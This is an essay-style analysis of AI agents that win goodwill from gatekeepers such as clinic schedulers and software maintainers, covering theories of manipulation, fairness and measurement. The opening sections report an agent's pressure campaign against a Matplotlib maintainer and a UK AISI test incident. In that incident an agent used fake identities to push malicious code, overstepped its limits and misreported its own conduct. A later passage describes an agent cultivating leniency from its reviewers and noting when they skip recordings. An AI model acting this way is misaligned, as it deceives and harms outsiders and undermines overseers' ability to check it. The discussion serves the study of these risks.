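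It is unclear how much the agent did on its own. Its operator later came forward anonymously and described it as a social experiment, according to what appears to be a Longterm Wiki copy of a later post by Shambaugh. The operator had switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing, and did not explain why it kept running for six days after the attack. 404 Media cautions that people have overhyped agents like these, and that a social network supposedly full of them contained a lot of obviously human activity.

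Whoever was responsible for the blog post, it outlasts the pull request and anyone can use it, as with the notes in version (c). It could also affect decisions outside Matplotlib, since other maintainers now have a reason to hesitate before refusing an agent. Davidovitz and Cohen pointed out that staff sometimes bend rules for clients they fear. An agent can therefore gain lasting influence even over gatekeepers who dislike it.

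The other case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. In July 2026 it gave agents a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and the institute found no resulting harm. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent considered continuing under a new identity, which is an extreme example of someone with no reputation to lose.

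This behaviour was uncommon and occurred under unusual test conditions. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of these among Mythos 5's 43 runs. The institute had deliberately switched off some of the usual safeguards, and a mistake in the instructions made the exercise in some runs look impossible without exceeding the agent's limits. But some agents also exceeded their limits when they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly. We can't infer from these runs how often an assistant doing everyday tasks, such as booking haircuts, would do anything similar.

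The institute then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 8% or less for the other six. Anthropic's later models did so in at most 1% of runs, but they also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested, so the researchers could not tell whether they had become better behaved or better at recognising tests. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it reasoned that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

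Järviniemi and colleagues also replayed the original incident with extra information showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When asked directly, Mythos 5 increasingly said that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm someone, but it still attacked when they let it carry on with the task. A developer who wants to know whether an agent is cultivating receptionists should therefore check what it does on its calls, since its own account of its conduct may be unreliable.

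The fake identities resemble the impatient strangers in the XZ Utils case, who also made it look as though several people wanted the same thing. The XZ Utils maintainer gave way to them when a helpful volunteer was ready to take on the work. The maintainer in the AISI incident apparently had no such relationship with the people pressing him, and he refused. Two cases prove little, but it is plausible that people become wary when strangers press them and relax around a helper they trust. The institute says that in several instances the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, which rapport is likely to reduce.

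### Goodwill with the people who supervise the agent

A maintainer who reviews an agent's code is a gatekeeper and, during the review, also a check on the agent. Other people check agents as their main work, such as those who test models before release or read transcripts of suspicious calls. A user who approves Gemini's plan before it makes a phone call is also checking the agent, in a small way.

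Winning goodwill from the people who oversee an agent calls for the strictest standard, because it makes every other problem harder to catch. When a scheduler goes easy on an agent, one patient waits longer, and her manager may notice. But if the person who reads the agent's transcripts goes easy on it, the agent can win the same leniency from the next hundred schedulers without anyone noticing.

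Christiano's essay explains why supervisors can't rely on their impression of a system. If people give more influence to systems that seem nice and straightforward, then seeming that way becomes the best strategy for any system that seeks influence. A careless test for niceness could make matters worse, since such a system would work hard to pass it. Christiano thought efforts to suppress influence-seeking could work only while the people making them understood more than the system did.

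Supervisors have to trust an agent on some basis, and a clear, pleasant agent is easier to supervise than a surly one. Courtesy is as harmless here as anywhere, and a long record of checked work is a good reason to check a little less. But a supervisor should be able to give that reason to a colleague who has never spoken to the agent. It would persuade the colleague to hear that the supervisor went through sixty of the agent's calls and found that it reported every refusal accurately. The colleague should not be persuaded just because the supervisor has worked with the agent for months and finds it very conscientious.

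Users are an awkward case because companies want people to like their assistants, and most users prefer this too. But a user who has grown fond of an agent may stop reading the plans it submits for approval. The agent doesn't need that fondness to do its tasks, and its developer should not rely on it in place of the user's attention.

An agent can also gain influence over its supervisors without being friendly. For example, it might keep a note that one reviewer rarely opens the recordings on Friday afternoons. No user's task would require that information, and its only use would be to get past the reviewer.

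## When friendliness becomes manipulation

An agent manipulates the person who answers its call if it gets around their judgement instead of informing it. This is true however the agent uses the goodwill afterwards, even if it forgets the call immediately. Philosophers disagree about which kinds of influence count as manipulation, and charm is a hard case for most of their theories.

Robert Noggle surveys those theories in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026). In his example, Irving has failed to reason Tonya into changing her plans, so he might try charming her into wanting to please him. That is the first tactic on Noggle's list, which also includes exaggerating, nagging and sulking. It is hard to say what these tactics have in common. They fall somewhere between rational persuasion, which offers people good reasons, and coercion,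 which forces them. Dressing well for a job interview also falls between the two, though few people would call it manipulative.

### Three accounts of manipulation

One account is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this would cover subliminal advertising, if it worked as well as people imagine, but none of Irving's tactics, since Tonya still thinks about what to do. A looser version counts every influence other than a good reason as manipulation, which would include wearing a suit to an interview.

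Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation more narrowly, as using information technology to covertly influence people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert in this sense if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. AI researchers still often think of manipulation this way. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, describes it as often covert but doesn't make secrecy part of the definition.

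A second account treats manipulation as trickery. A manipulator may get someone to adopt a false belief, as a liar does, or a faulty emotion or desire. In Noggle's own early version, an emotion is faulty if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention is faulty if it focuses on something that matters little to the choice. Shakespeare's Iago does all of this to Othello. But Noggle admits that the account has trouble with "charm offensives", which need not leave anyone with a faulty belief or feeling.

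On the third account, manipulation is pressure that stops short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave the example of a doctor who lets a patient know that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best option, but takes it to stay on good terms. Most philosophers who write about pressure say it is only one form of manipulation.

### Four remarks to a scheduler

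Suppose an agent phones the clinic, says that it is an AI, and hopes to get its user Thursday's cancelled appointment. On four different calls it makes one of these remarks:

- Thanks: "Thank you for checking that for me."
- A true compliment: "You explained the waiting list better than the clinic's website does." The website really is worse.
- An invented shared experience: "I've had one of those mornings too. The last clinic kept me on hold for forty minutes." No clinic did.
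- Tailored fondness: "I'm always glad when it's you who answers. I don't think the doctors realise how much you do." The agent has a profile of the scheduler, drawn from earlier calls, which notes that she feels the doctors take her for granted.

The table shows how each account most naturally classifies the remarks, assuming that every remark makes her more willing to give the user the place.

| Remark | Any non-rational influence | Hidden influence | Trickery | Pressure |
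|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks | Yes | No | No | No |
| True compliment | Yes | Only if she misses its purpose | Probably not | No |
| Invented experience | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tailored fondness | Yes | Yes | Probably | Perhaps |

A definition of manipulation that includes saying "thank you" is too broad for most purposes. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen is willing to accept one almost that broad. Cohen argues that manipulation isn't even typically bad, because people constantly use mild forms of it to calm each other's nerves and get past awkward moments. Cohen may be right, but we would then need another word for the kind people object to.

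The compliment is a harder case. The scheduler comes to believe something true, and it is reasonable for her to be pleased. But her skill at explaining a waiting list has nothing to do with who needs the doctor most. If her good mood makes the user's symptoms seem more serious, it has affected a decision to which it is irrelevant, and there are grounds for objection under the trickery account. The same compliment would be harmless at the end of a call about opening hours.

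In *Flattery*, Eylon and Heyd (2008) raise a different objection, that a flatterer's compliment is counterfeit even when it is true, because the flatterer would have given a false one just as readily if that had been more useful. So if the agent would have praised the scheduler's patience had she explained the list badly, its compliment is no evidence of how well she explains things.

The invented wait on hold is the clearest case of trickery, although people tell each other fibs like it every day. Most people would consider the tailored fondness worse, but whether it counts as trickery may depend on whether the agent is in fact fond of the scheduler. It fits Susser and colleagues' definition more clearly, because the agent has found and targeted a vulnerability in how she feels about her work, and she can't easily discover this. She may also feel some pressure not to disappoint a caller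 who is always glad to hear from her.

### Manipulation without a manipulator

Most accounts that define manipulation as trickery assume a manipulator who means to lead someone astray. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that this assumption fits a person using AI as a tool better than the AI itself, which may have no intentions. It also warns against treating emotional language as a sign of manipulation, since manipulation doesn't require it and not all emotional language is manipulative.

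An AI agent may show fondness tailored to a gatekeeper without anyone having intended it. A company might test thousands of ways of speaking on the phone and keep whichever ones got the earliest appointments. Noggle describes algorithms of this kind and several ways to classify them. We could say that manipulation never requires intention, that these systems don't manipulate, or that they manipulate only in a looser sense.

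*(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) instead defines manipulation as careless influence. On this view, a manipulator wants someone to do something and picks a method without caring whether it shows them any reasons they may have to do it. A company that keeps whatever works is careless in this way. Any of the remarks, even the thanks, would count as manipulative if an agent chose it simply because it worked. But Klenk doesn't think manipulation is wrong by definition, and suspects it is often permissible, as when parents deal with small children.

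*Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) defines manipulation by its effect on the person, regardless of the AI's state of mind. A statement is manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, with all the relevant information and enough time to think. In version (b) of the clinic example, the scheduler passed over two equally urgent patients who had waited longer. She would probably not have endorsed that choice if she had reviewed all three records the next morning.

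Tarsney proposes this as a stricter standard than the one people apply to each other. We tolerate a teacher who tells every student "I am confident that you can master this material", because we expect such encouragement and can allow for it. People are also roughly equal in their ability to influence one another. A scheduler has had years to learn how patients flatter her, but little practice with software that may have made a million calls.

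This standard seems the most useful of the options because it concerns the scheduler's decision and doesn't require anyone to work out what the agent was thinking. Awkwardly, it would count even a plain "thank you" as manipulative if it happened to tip her decision the wrong way. The agent could hardly have foreseen that, though it could have foreseen the effect of telling her that the doctors don't appreciate her.

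### Does an AI's warmth mislead?

An agent that says it is always glad to reach the scheduler may feel nothing. The sociologist Sherry Turkle writes that "simulated feeling is never feeling, simulated love is never love", a line Danaher quotes in *Robot Betrayal*. Turkle thinks machines that laugh, cry or show concern trick people into believing in a relationship that isn't mutual.

In their work on flattery, Eylon and Heyd argue that people enjoy honest compliments partly because these belong to relationships of respect or friendship, and that flattery imitates the relationship as well as the praise. On this view, a scheduler who values the agent's fondness has mistaken an imitation for a relationship that matters to her.

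If the scheduler has no particular belief about what goes on inside the software, it is hard to say what false belief she holds. But Hazlett, in *Truthfulness without Truth*, argues that lying is bad in the way a false promise is bad, not because of the harm of false belief. Hazlett writes about lying, but the idea extends naturally to warmth. A caller who is fond of the scheduler would ask how she was after a month's sick leave, and might put off asking for a favour when she was having a terrible morning. An agent that expresses fondness only to get appointments will do these things only if they help it get appointments. When it fails to do them, it lets her down, whatever she believed about its feelings.

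The opposing case starts with the scheduler's own manners. When she says "lovely to hear from you" to her fortieth caller of the day, she isn't lying, and no caller thinks she was looking forward to the call. Eylon and Heyd themselves say that politeness is conventional, so people don't judge it by whether it's true. *On Hypocrisy* makes a similar point about acting, where the audience understands that the performer's real beliefs are irrelevant.

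The robot ethicists Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell, whose work Danaher discusses, explain this through the norms of different conversations. If a friend asks what you thought of their poem and you reply, "You must have put a lot of work into it," you have dodged the question, but friends allow each other that. Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel go further and argue that emotional signals mainly help people coordinate, so a robot's smile can serve that purpose without reporting an inner state.

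Danaher defends AI warmth on different grounds. We can't look into other people's minds, so we judge whether they care about us by how they behave, and Danaher thinks we should judge robots the same way. A robot could still falsely appear to feel something under this standard, because Danaher requires its behaviour to be consistent and reasonably complete. A robot that is affectionate on some days and acts against your interests on others may be a "false friend".

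The tailored fondness fails that test. The agent says it appreciates the scheduler, then uses a grievance about her job to get her to break a rule, which her manager could discipline her for. Turkle and Danaher disagree about what an AI can feel, but both have grounds to object.

Ordinary politeness is much easier to defend, because everyone knows that people say things like "thank you" to everyone. The scheduler doesn't take it as a sign that she is special, and the agent doesn't need her to. But the compliment in version (b), that she was the first helpful person the agent had spoken to all day, pleases her only if she thinks the agent doesn't say it to everyone, and it may say it to every receptionist in the city.

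Many AI systems already use both kinds of warmth. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) identified 17 human-like behaviours in AI responses, including language that builds rapport and a cheerful enthusiasm that simulates human warmth. Developers can also adjust how strongly an AI pursues a relationship. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) made a language model more or less relationship-seeking by varying the strength of a single adjustment to its internal workings. In a check with 297 people, relationship-seeking rose steadily with the setting and the model remained coherent. The study then assigned 2,028 British adults to different settings, and each talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

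If an agent's fondness comes from a setting like that, the developer chose how strong it is, and the scheduler can't learn from it what the agent thinks of her. Call-centre managers also tell their staff to sound friendly, but a human who speaks to the same clinic forty times a day will eventually form a real opinion of the person who answers, and that opinion tends to show.

Warmth can also mislead a gatekeeper about what the agent is doing. Danaher considers this more serious than simulated feeling, and gives the example of a robot that politely turns its eyes away while a hidden camera keeps recording. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) warns that people may tell an AI more about themselves if they think of it as a friend, even though the information goes to a company.

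Something like this happens in version (c), where the scheduler mentions her daughter's exams to what sounds like a sympathetic listener, and the agent stores the detail to use on behalf of strangers. Danaher calls this kind of concealment betrayal. She would have been misled even if the sympathy were real, so we can object to version (c) without deciding whether machines have feelings.

### What disclosure leaves in place

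*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) lists pretending to be human as one way a model can deceive people. An agent avoids this deception by saying it is an AI at the start of the call. It then can't claim to have a daughter taking exams, but it could still lie about having spent forty minutes on hold, which sounds plausible because AI agents do spend a lot of time on hold.

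Disclosure may do less to reduce people's sense that they owe a favour, which was mainly why they bought raffle tickets in Regan's experiment. The scheduler may know that software doesn't need repaying and still feel mean about refusing it. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry listed tactics that people might call manipulative, including doing someone a small favour so that they feel obliged.

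People can be influenced even when they understand how the influence works. Klenk imagines Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who sees more and more adverts for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She understands why they appear, but she still begins to doubt her plan not to have children. The case is invented, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but anyone who has bought something after complaining about the advert will find it believable.

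People may also go along with a deception willingly. Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026), in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, discuss what the media scholar Simone Natale calls "banal deception", the subtle, everyday kind that people take some part in themselves. They suggest adding friction to protect users. At a clinic, that could mean asking the scheduler to type in a medical reason whenever she moves someone up the list, which would give her a chance to notice if she doesn't have one.

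Saying "I'm an AI assistant calling for Mr Patel" also leaves out most of what she would want to know about the fondness the agent tailored to her, including that it has a profile of her and where it got the line about the doctors.

### Can a gatekeeper agree to be charmed?

The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that people who value their autonomy would not reject every kind of manipulation. Romance involves a good deal of it, and few people would want a courtship based entirely on rational argument. Theatre audiences pay to have their emotions manipulated. A scheduler might likewise say that she knows the agent is exaggerating its warmth and prefers this to forty curt calls a day. There seems to be no reason to overrule her about her own calls.

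But she would have to agree to be charmed before it starts, knowing about the profile. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines consent, so her agreement would mean little after ten minutes of fondness tailored to her. Staying on the line doesn't show that she agrees, because answering the phone is her job.

The scheduler also can't reasonably be expected to protect herself by spotting every false compliment. Eylon and Heyd point out that trusting people are the most exposed to flattery, and that a skilful flatterer may be impossible to detect. She could protect herself completely only by suspecting everyone who is nice to her, which would make working on a front desk miserable. Still, Eylon and Heyd hold that the person flattered shares responsibility for the flattery, and bears more of it when they have more power. The scheduler may not feel powerful, but she has some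 power because she controls the appointments.

Even if a receptionist gives informed agreement in advance to let an agent take up her time and play on her feelings, she is agreeing only for herself. She can't agree on behalf of patients who have waited longer to let the agent's charm affect who sees the doctor on Thursday.

### Would the influence survive an explanation?

A popular test for manipulation is publicity, meaning whether the agent's approach would still work if someone told the scheduler exactly what it was doing and why. Reading the agent's notes aloud to her is one version of this test, which follows naturally from the view that manipulation is hidden influence. The test gives the right answer in easy cases. Worsening symptoms would still be just as good a reason after the explanation, while the line about the doctors would probably make her wince.

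However, the test misses open manipulation. In an example Klenk takes from Anne Barnhill, a father keeps telling his daughter that he and her mother will be "sick with fear" if she goes to New York. She can see what he is doing, but she feels so guilty that she cancels her trip. In an example from Moti Gorin, an employee is competing for a promotion with a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic, so he openly drinks in front of her and offers her drinks.

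Flattery can also still work after it has been explained. Eylon and Heyd cite the conspirator in *Julius Caesar* who tells Caesar that Caesar hates flatterers. Caesar agrees, "being then most flattered". An agent could try the same thing by telling the scheduler that she is far too experienced to fall for charm.

Defenders of the hidden-influence view can reply that the daughter knew what was happening and acted on a bad reason. Klenk thinks this gets the responsibility wrong. If manipulation has to stay hidden, then whether a sales patter is manipulative depends on whether the customer notices the trick, even though the salesperson does the same thing either way. This view also encourages regulators to train the public to spot manipulation instead of stopping the people who do it.

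Some decent behaviour also fails the test. Most jokes stop working once they are explained, and Eylon and Heyd observe that tact works only if the other person doesn't notice it. Suppose the scheduler contradicts herself about which form the patient needs. A tactful agent asks her to go through the forms once more and doesn't mention the slip. If someone told her why, she would feel the embarrassment the agent had tried to spare her.

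A better test is whether she would object to the influence once she understood it. She would probably be grateful for the tact, while the recovering alcoholic would certainly object to the drinks. Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions improve on this test by giving her all the relevant information and time to think, so that her answer doesn't depend on a mood the agent has just put her in. Researchers could also put people in those conditions and see what they choose.

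The thanks would pass easily, and so would the true compliment, as long as it cheered her up and didn't affect the waiting list. She might mildly resent the invented wait on hold, and would probably resent the profile much more. But this question covers only her objections, and the two patients who had waited longer may also object.

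## Fairness to the people who have no friendly agent

Suppose the agent in version (b) of the clinic example had said nothing false, kept no notes, and left the scheduler content with how it had treated her. Two equally urgent patients who had waited longer would still have missed out on Thursday's appointment because she enjoyed the agent's call. Their complaint is about her reason for choosing, so they can make it even if nobody deceived her.

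### Deciding on relevant grounds

Impartiality means deciding cases only on grounds that the rules or purpose of the service make relevant. Rothstein and Teorell (2008) argued in *What Is Quality of Government?* that impartiality is what makes a government good at exercising power, as distinct from winning power fairly. By their definition, officials carrying out a law or policy may consider only the facts about a case that the law or policy specified beforehand, and must ignore whether they like the person.

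Impartiality is a stricter standard than a ban on corruption, which Rothstein and Teorell treat as a breach of impartiality for private gain. The scheduler gained at most a few pleasant minutes, and few people would call her corrupt, but she was still partial. The clinic could choose its own rule, such as seeing children or patients from remote villages first, and a scheduler who applied that rule evenly would be impartial. But she may not decide on her own to favor patients whose callers amuse her.

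Read literally, their definition would also stop her from considering anything the rule's writers failed to foresee, such as a patient whose only carer is about to go into hospital. Adding the purpose of the service to the definition would let her consider such cases. The clinic's list exists to get people to a doctor before they come to harm, so she could take the carer into account but not the joke about the hold music.

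Some feminist scholars object that good frontline work depends on responding to people as individuals. Nobody wants a nurse to give every patient the same ten minutes, or a preschool teacher to comfort a crying child according to a schedule. Rothstein and Teorell reply that a nurse who spends longer with sicker patients is being impartial, because nursing exists to meet need. Parents would object only if the teacher gave more comfort to children whose families had bribed her. In *Equity and equality in street-level public service delivery*, Raaphorst, Lotta and colleagues (2025) distinguish treating like cases alike from treating unlike cases differently so that people end up with similar outcomes. Neither principle helps the user in version (b), whose case was no more urgent than the other two patients' and who had waited less time.

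The reply works less well for help that depends on a worker's feelings. In the same collection, Einat Lavee describes frontline staff who buy food for clients, counsel them after hours, or use personal contacts to get them a service. No formal criteria determine who gets this help, and Lavee thinks it can ease one person's hardship while widening the gap between the clients staff like and everyone else. But telling staff to stop unless they can do it for everyone would mostly mean fewer people got help. It seems better to ask whose resources they are using. The scheduler can spend her own lunch break explaining a form to a caller she likes, but the Thursday appointment isn't hers to give as a favor.

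Public employees may be no better than other people at separating a person's manner from their claim to help. *Differentiation or Discrimination?* (Dietrich, Jankowski and colleagues, 2023) asked Germans to choose which of two equally eligible welfare recipients should get help first. People from the public and private sectors chose in much the same way, mainly by need and by how the recipients had behaved. The experiment did not test charm. However, earlier research that Dietrich and colleagues review found that people consider a grateful person more deserving, and an AI agent can express gratitude on every call.

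### A clinic, an airline desk and a software project

Rothstein and Teorell apply impartiality to the state and accept other norms elsewhere. A judge who must ignore friendship in court may favour friends at home and drive a hard bargain when selling a house. Businesses may pursue their own interests, though they should deal with anyone regardless of family, ethnicity or religion. A café owner who gives free coffee to customers she likes therefore wrongs nobody, because her other customers had no claim to free coffee.

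Whether a service is public or private matters less than whether people already have a claim to what the gatekeeper is giving out. If the clinic were a private business, its patients would still have joined the list on the understanding that urgency decides the order, and they would have the same complaint. Public services almost always create such claims, but businesses do so only sometimes.

When a flight is cancelled, airline staff may be free to do a pleasant passenger a favour, such as giving them a lounge pass or a better seat. But if forty stranded passengers need the last twelve seats on the next flight, all forty have a claim to one because they have all paid to travel. The airline can rank them by a rule it is willing to announce, such as frequent flyers first, and European Union law requires priority for people with reduced mobility and for unaccompanied children. If staff instead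 give a seat to the passenger with the nicest agent, someone who would have had it under those rules spends the night at the airport.

Fairness is harder to judge in volunteer software projects. Unpaid maintainers don't owe strangers their free time, and may answer the friendliest messages first. But when they decide whether to merge code, users need them to judge the code and not its author's manner, because the decision affects everyone who uses the program. There is still some unfairness in who gets attention. A fault that affects only blind users could go unfixed for years if nobody who reports it is friendly. That would be unfortunate, but it is hard to say that a volunteer who never promised to fix it has treated anyone unjustly.

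### Who already gets a warm reception

The clinic's list was not perfectly fair before AI agents started calling. Einstein and Glick (2015), in *Does Race Affect Access to Government Services?*, emailed 1,017 American public housing authorities under names that suggested a white, black or Hispanic sender, asking how to apply and how long the wait would be. Reply rates were similar, at about 58% for white names, 61% for black names and 53% for Hispanic names. But 61% of replies to white senders greeted them by name, compared with 41% of replies to Hispanic senders. Einstein and Glick suggested that a cold reply might discourage people from following up, though they did not test this.

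That gap in friendliness may not be real. Weller and colleagues repeated the experiment and did not find it, according to FORRT's *Does Race Affect Access to Government Services?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications.

*Racial Discrimination in Local Public Services* (2017) offers firmer evidence from a much larger experiment. Giulietti, Tonin and Vlassopoulos emailed simple questions to 19,079 local offices, including school districts, libraries and sheriffs. The offices answered 72% of emails from senders with distinctively white names and 68% of those from senders with distinctively black names. Among the replies, 74% of those to white names and 68% of those to black names were cordial, meaning that they used the sender's name or a greeting. The gap in reply rates was widest at sheriffs' offices, at about seven percentage points. A four-point gap is small for a single email, but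 it can add up for someone who has to contact many offices to find a school, a job and a home.

These experiments measured how warmly staff treat the public. They didn't test what a warm caller can get from staff, but they still matter for rapport because someone who meets a cooler reception has to work harder to build it. An agent may not remove this disadvantage. Gemini gives the user's name at the start of a Call for Me conversation, so an agent phoning for Tyrone Washington, one of the names in the experiment, might get the same reception he would.

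Confidence is also unevenly spread. In *Negotiating Opportunities* (2018), the sociologist Jessica Calarco described middle-class and working-class children at the same American school. The middle-class children asked more often and more persistently for help, extra time and exceptions, and teachers frequently gave in even when they wanted to refuse. Many working-class children had learned at home not to bother the teacher. Both groups might well keep these habits as adults when they phone a clinic.

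Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan's *Administrative Burden* (2018) divides the costs of dealing with government into learning costs (finding out what is available), compliance costs (completing the paperwork) and psychological costs (stress and stigma). Herd and Moynihan argue that these fall hardest on people who have the least money, time or health to spare. A confident caller can reduce all three by getting a clerk to explain the form, so people without a friendly agent miss out on practical help as well as a pleasant conversation.

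### An advocate for everyone

Agents could speak up for users who are shy, busy, disabled or not fluent in the local language, as confident people already do for themselves. Someone who stammers may dread the phone. A night-shift worker can't wait on hold at eleven in the morning, and a recent immigrant may know what hurts but not how to say it in English. It would be odd to tell these people that using an agent is unfair to callers who never needed one.

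In *AI Agents Hit The Phones*, Loosemore (2026) asks whether British services might have to accept calls from AI agents as a "reasonable adjustment", a change that equality law requires organisations to make for disabled people. He also worries that people with no such need will try to exploit the law. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) predict that agents run for the public good could fill in forms and pursue benefits for people who don't know they qualify, and cite Taiwan's digital public infrastructure as a precedent. They also think using agents may come to require less technical skill, and point to ChatGPT, whose plain-language interface helped it spread quickly in low- and middle-income countries.

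The same paper gives reasons to expect the opposite. People may differ in whether they can get an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run. Wealthy users could buy premium agents that are better at getting results from hospitals and courts, and services designed around agents could leave people without one worse off than they are now. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that agents may work worse in some languages, which would hurt some of the people the levelling argument is meant to help. Google's free version of Tasks suggests that basic access could spread quickly, but Call for Me still requires a subscription and a new phone.

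Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows how hard the disadvantage of a weaker agent can be to notice. In this experiment, 69 employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings in an office marketplace. In two of the four versions of the market, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model. The stronger model sold the same item for $3.64 more on average than the weaker one, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 with the stronger model and $38 with the weaker one. Yet participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair, and of the 28 who had used both models in these markets, 11 preferred what the weaker one had got them.

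Telling AI agents to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to sales or prices. If calls to gatekeepers work the same way, a poor person with a polite but weak agent would still be at a disadvantage. But the agents were dealing with one another on behalf of volunteers from an AI company, and a receptionist may respond to different things.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) describes proposed remedies that include a baseline service for everyone and credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar ability. The credentials would do little for a patient phoning a human scheduler. A free agent that can explain symptoms accurately in forty languages would help that patient a great deal, mostly for reasons unrelated to charm.

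### Ten slots and thirty callers

Suppose a clinic has ten open appointments and thirty callers who are equally urgent and joined the list on the same day. If the scheduler draws lots, each caller has a one-in-three chance. Now suppose some callers have equally charming agents.

The table shows two ways she might favour callers with charming agents. In the stronger version, she offers them appointments before anyone else, drawing lots if there are more of them than appointments. In the milder version, she gives out six appointments by lot among all thirty callers and favours those with charming agents only for the last four.

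| Charming agents | Charm affects all ten slots | Charm affects the last four |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% with an agent, 31% without | 100% with an agent, 31% without |
| 15 | 67% with an agent, 0% without | 47% with an agent, 20% without |
| 30 | 33% for everyone | 33% for everyone |

One charming agent does little harm to any one person. Its user gains 67 percentage points, and the other 29 callers lose about two points each, which none of them would notice. People have tolerated charming secretaries under these conditions. If fifteen callers have such agents, each caller without one loses between 13 and 33 points.

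When all thirty callers have agents, the advantage disappears and everyone's chances return to what they were. The economist Fred Hirsch compared this kind of competition to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. Callers can't easily stop, because anyone who gave up their agent while the other 29 kept theirs would cut their chances from 33% to 20% in the milder version and to zero in the stronger one. If each agent spends four minutes on friendly chat, that also takes up two hours of the scheduler's time.

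The levelling argument looks strongest if the middle row describes the present. Suppose fifteen of the callers are naturally charming and need no agent. Giving agents to the other fifteen would then move everyone to the bottom row, a gain for people who have been losing out for years. But the clinic could get the same result without the two hours of chat by having the scheduler draw lots. Agents also might not get everyone to the bottom row. If people warm less to a caller they know is an AI, as several experiments suggest, the naturally charming will keep phoning for themselves and keep their advantage.

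Accurate advocacy is different because it is still useful when everyone has it. Suppose instead that ten of the thirty patients have got worse since their referral, and that five of those ten are too shy or too busy to tell the clinic. If all thirty have agents that report symptoms truthfully, the scheduler learns about those five and can give the appointments to the ten patients who need them most. The other twenty wait longer, but they could accept the reason.

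All of these numbers are invented, and nobody has yet observed charming agents filling a real waiting list. Real schedulers would also adapt. Charm might stop working on them after many friendly calls, though that would cause problems of its own.

### The people who answer the phone

Loosemore predicts that agents could vastly increase the number of calls to services, though he thinks British organisations probably have a few years to prepare. The effort of calling has always limited how many people ask for an earlier appointment and how often, but an agent can ask every morning at nine.

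There are early signs of strain, but no good counts yet. *UK Restaurants Push Back on AI Booking Bots After Meta's Muse Launch* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that British restaurants say AI agents are already phoning in bookings. Muse was not officially available in Britain at the time, so it is unclear whose agents they were. Kim mentions concern in South Korea that dealing with agents will tire out call-centre staff.

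Friendly calls can be tiring too. In *The Managed Heart* (1983), the sociologist Arlie Hochschild used "emotional labour" to mean managing one's own feelings to produce the manner an employer wants. She describes a passenger who asked a flight attendant why she wasn't smiling. The attendant told him to smile first, and when he did, she told him to hold it for fifteen hours. When an agent jokes with a scheduler, she may feel obliged to laugh, forty times a day, for software that doesn't need it. An AI caller could also be a relief. It doesn't shout, and if it sticks to business, she can be brisk without hurting anyone's feelings. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

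Staff may also start to distrust ordinary friendliness. *Your Next Caller Might Be an AI on Hold. Don't Hang Up* (Rosenberg, 2026) describes the author almost hanging up on a caller whose voice was "a little too polite". Rosenberg advises businesses on AI and offers an AI receptionist, so the story is also a sales pitch, but the reaction is plausible. If that suspicion became common, an elderly patient who was just being kind to receptionists would get guarded answers and might not know why.

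Organisations could respond by taking decisions away from the staff who answer calls. Dutch agencies did this for other reasons when they automated student grants and traffic fines, leaving frontline staff with almost nothing to decide (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002). A clinic could similarly fill cancelled appointments using software that ranks patients by a score and gives them no way to argue their case. No clinic is known to have done this because of AI callers, but the open-source projects that now refuse outside contributions have made a comparable choice.

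Charm would then stop working, and the two patients who had waited longer would get their turn. But a scheduler who can be swayed by charm can also accommodate a patient who can come only on Tuesdays, when her sister can drive her, or a man who panics in crowded waiting rooms and needs the first appointment of the day. If the form has no box for these needs, an agent will have no one to tell about them, however well it could explain them.

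## How rapport-based influence can be measured

A clinic considering taking decisions away from its schedulers would first want to know how much a friendly AI agent sways them. The tests that researchers and AI companies now use measure how well an AI gets on with people or how often it tries to manipulate them, but none counts the appointments that go to the wrong patient.

### Tests of social skill and power

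In *SOTOPIA*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) had language models and people play characters with private goals, such as buying a chair for $80 from someone who wants $90. Each conversation lasted up to 20 turns. A judge then scored both characters on seven scales, three of which bear on rapport. The relationship scale runs from −5 to 5 and measures how the conversation affected the characters' relationship and reputations. The other two run from −10 to 0. Characters lose points on the secret scale for revealing something they wanted to hide, and on the social-rule scale for breaking norms or laws.

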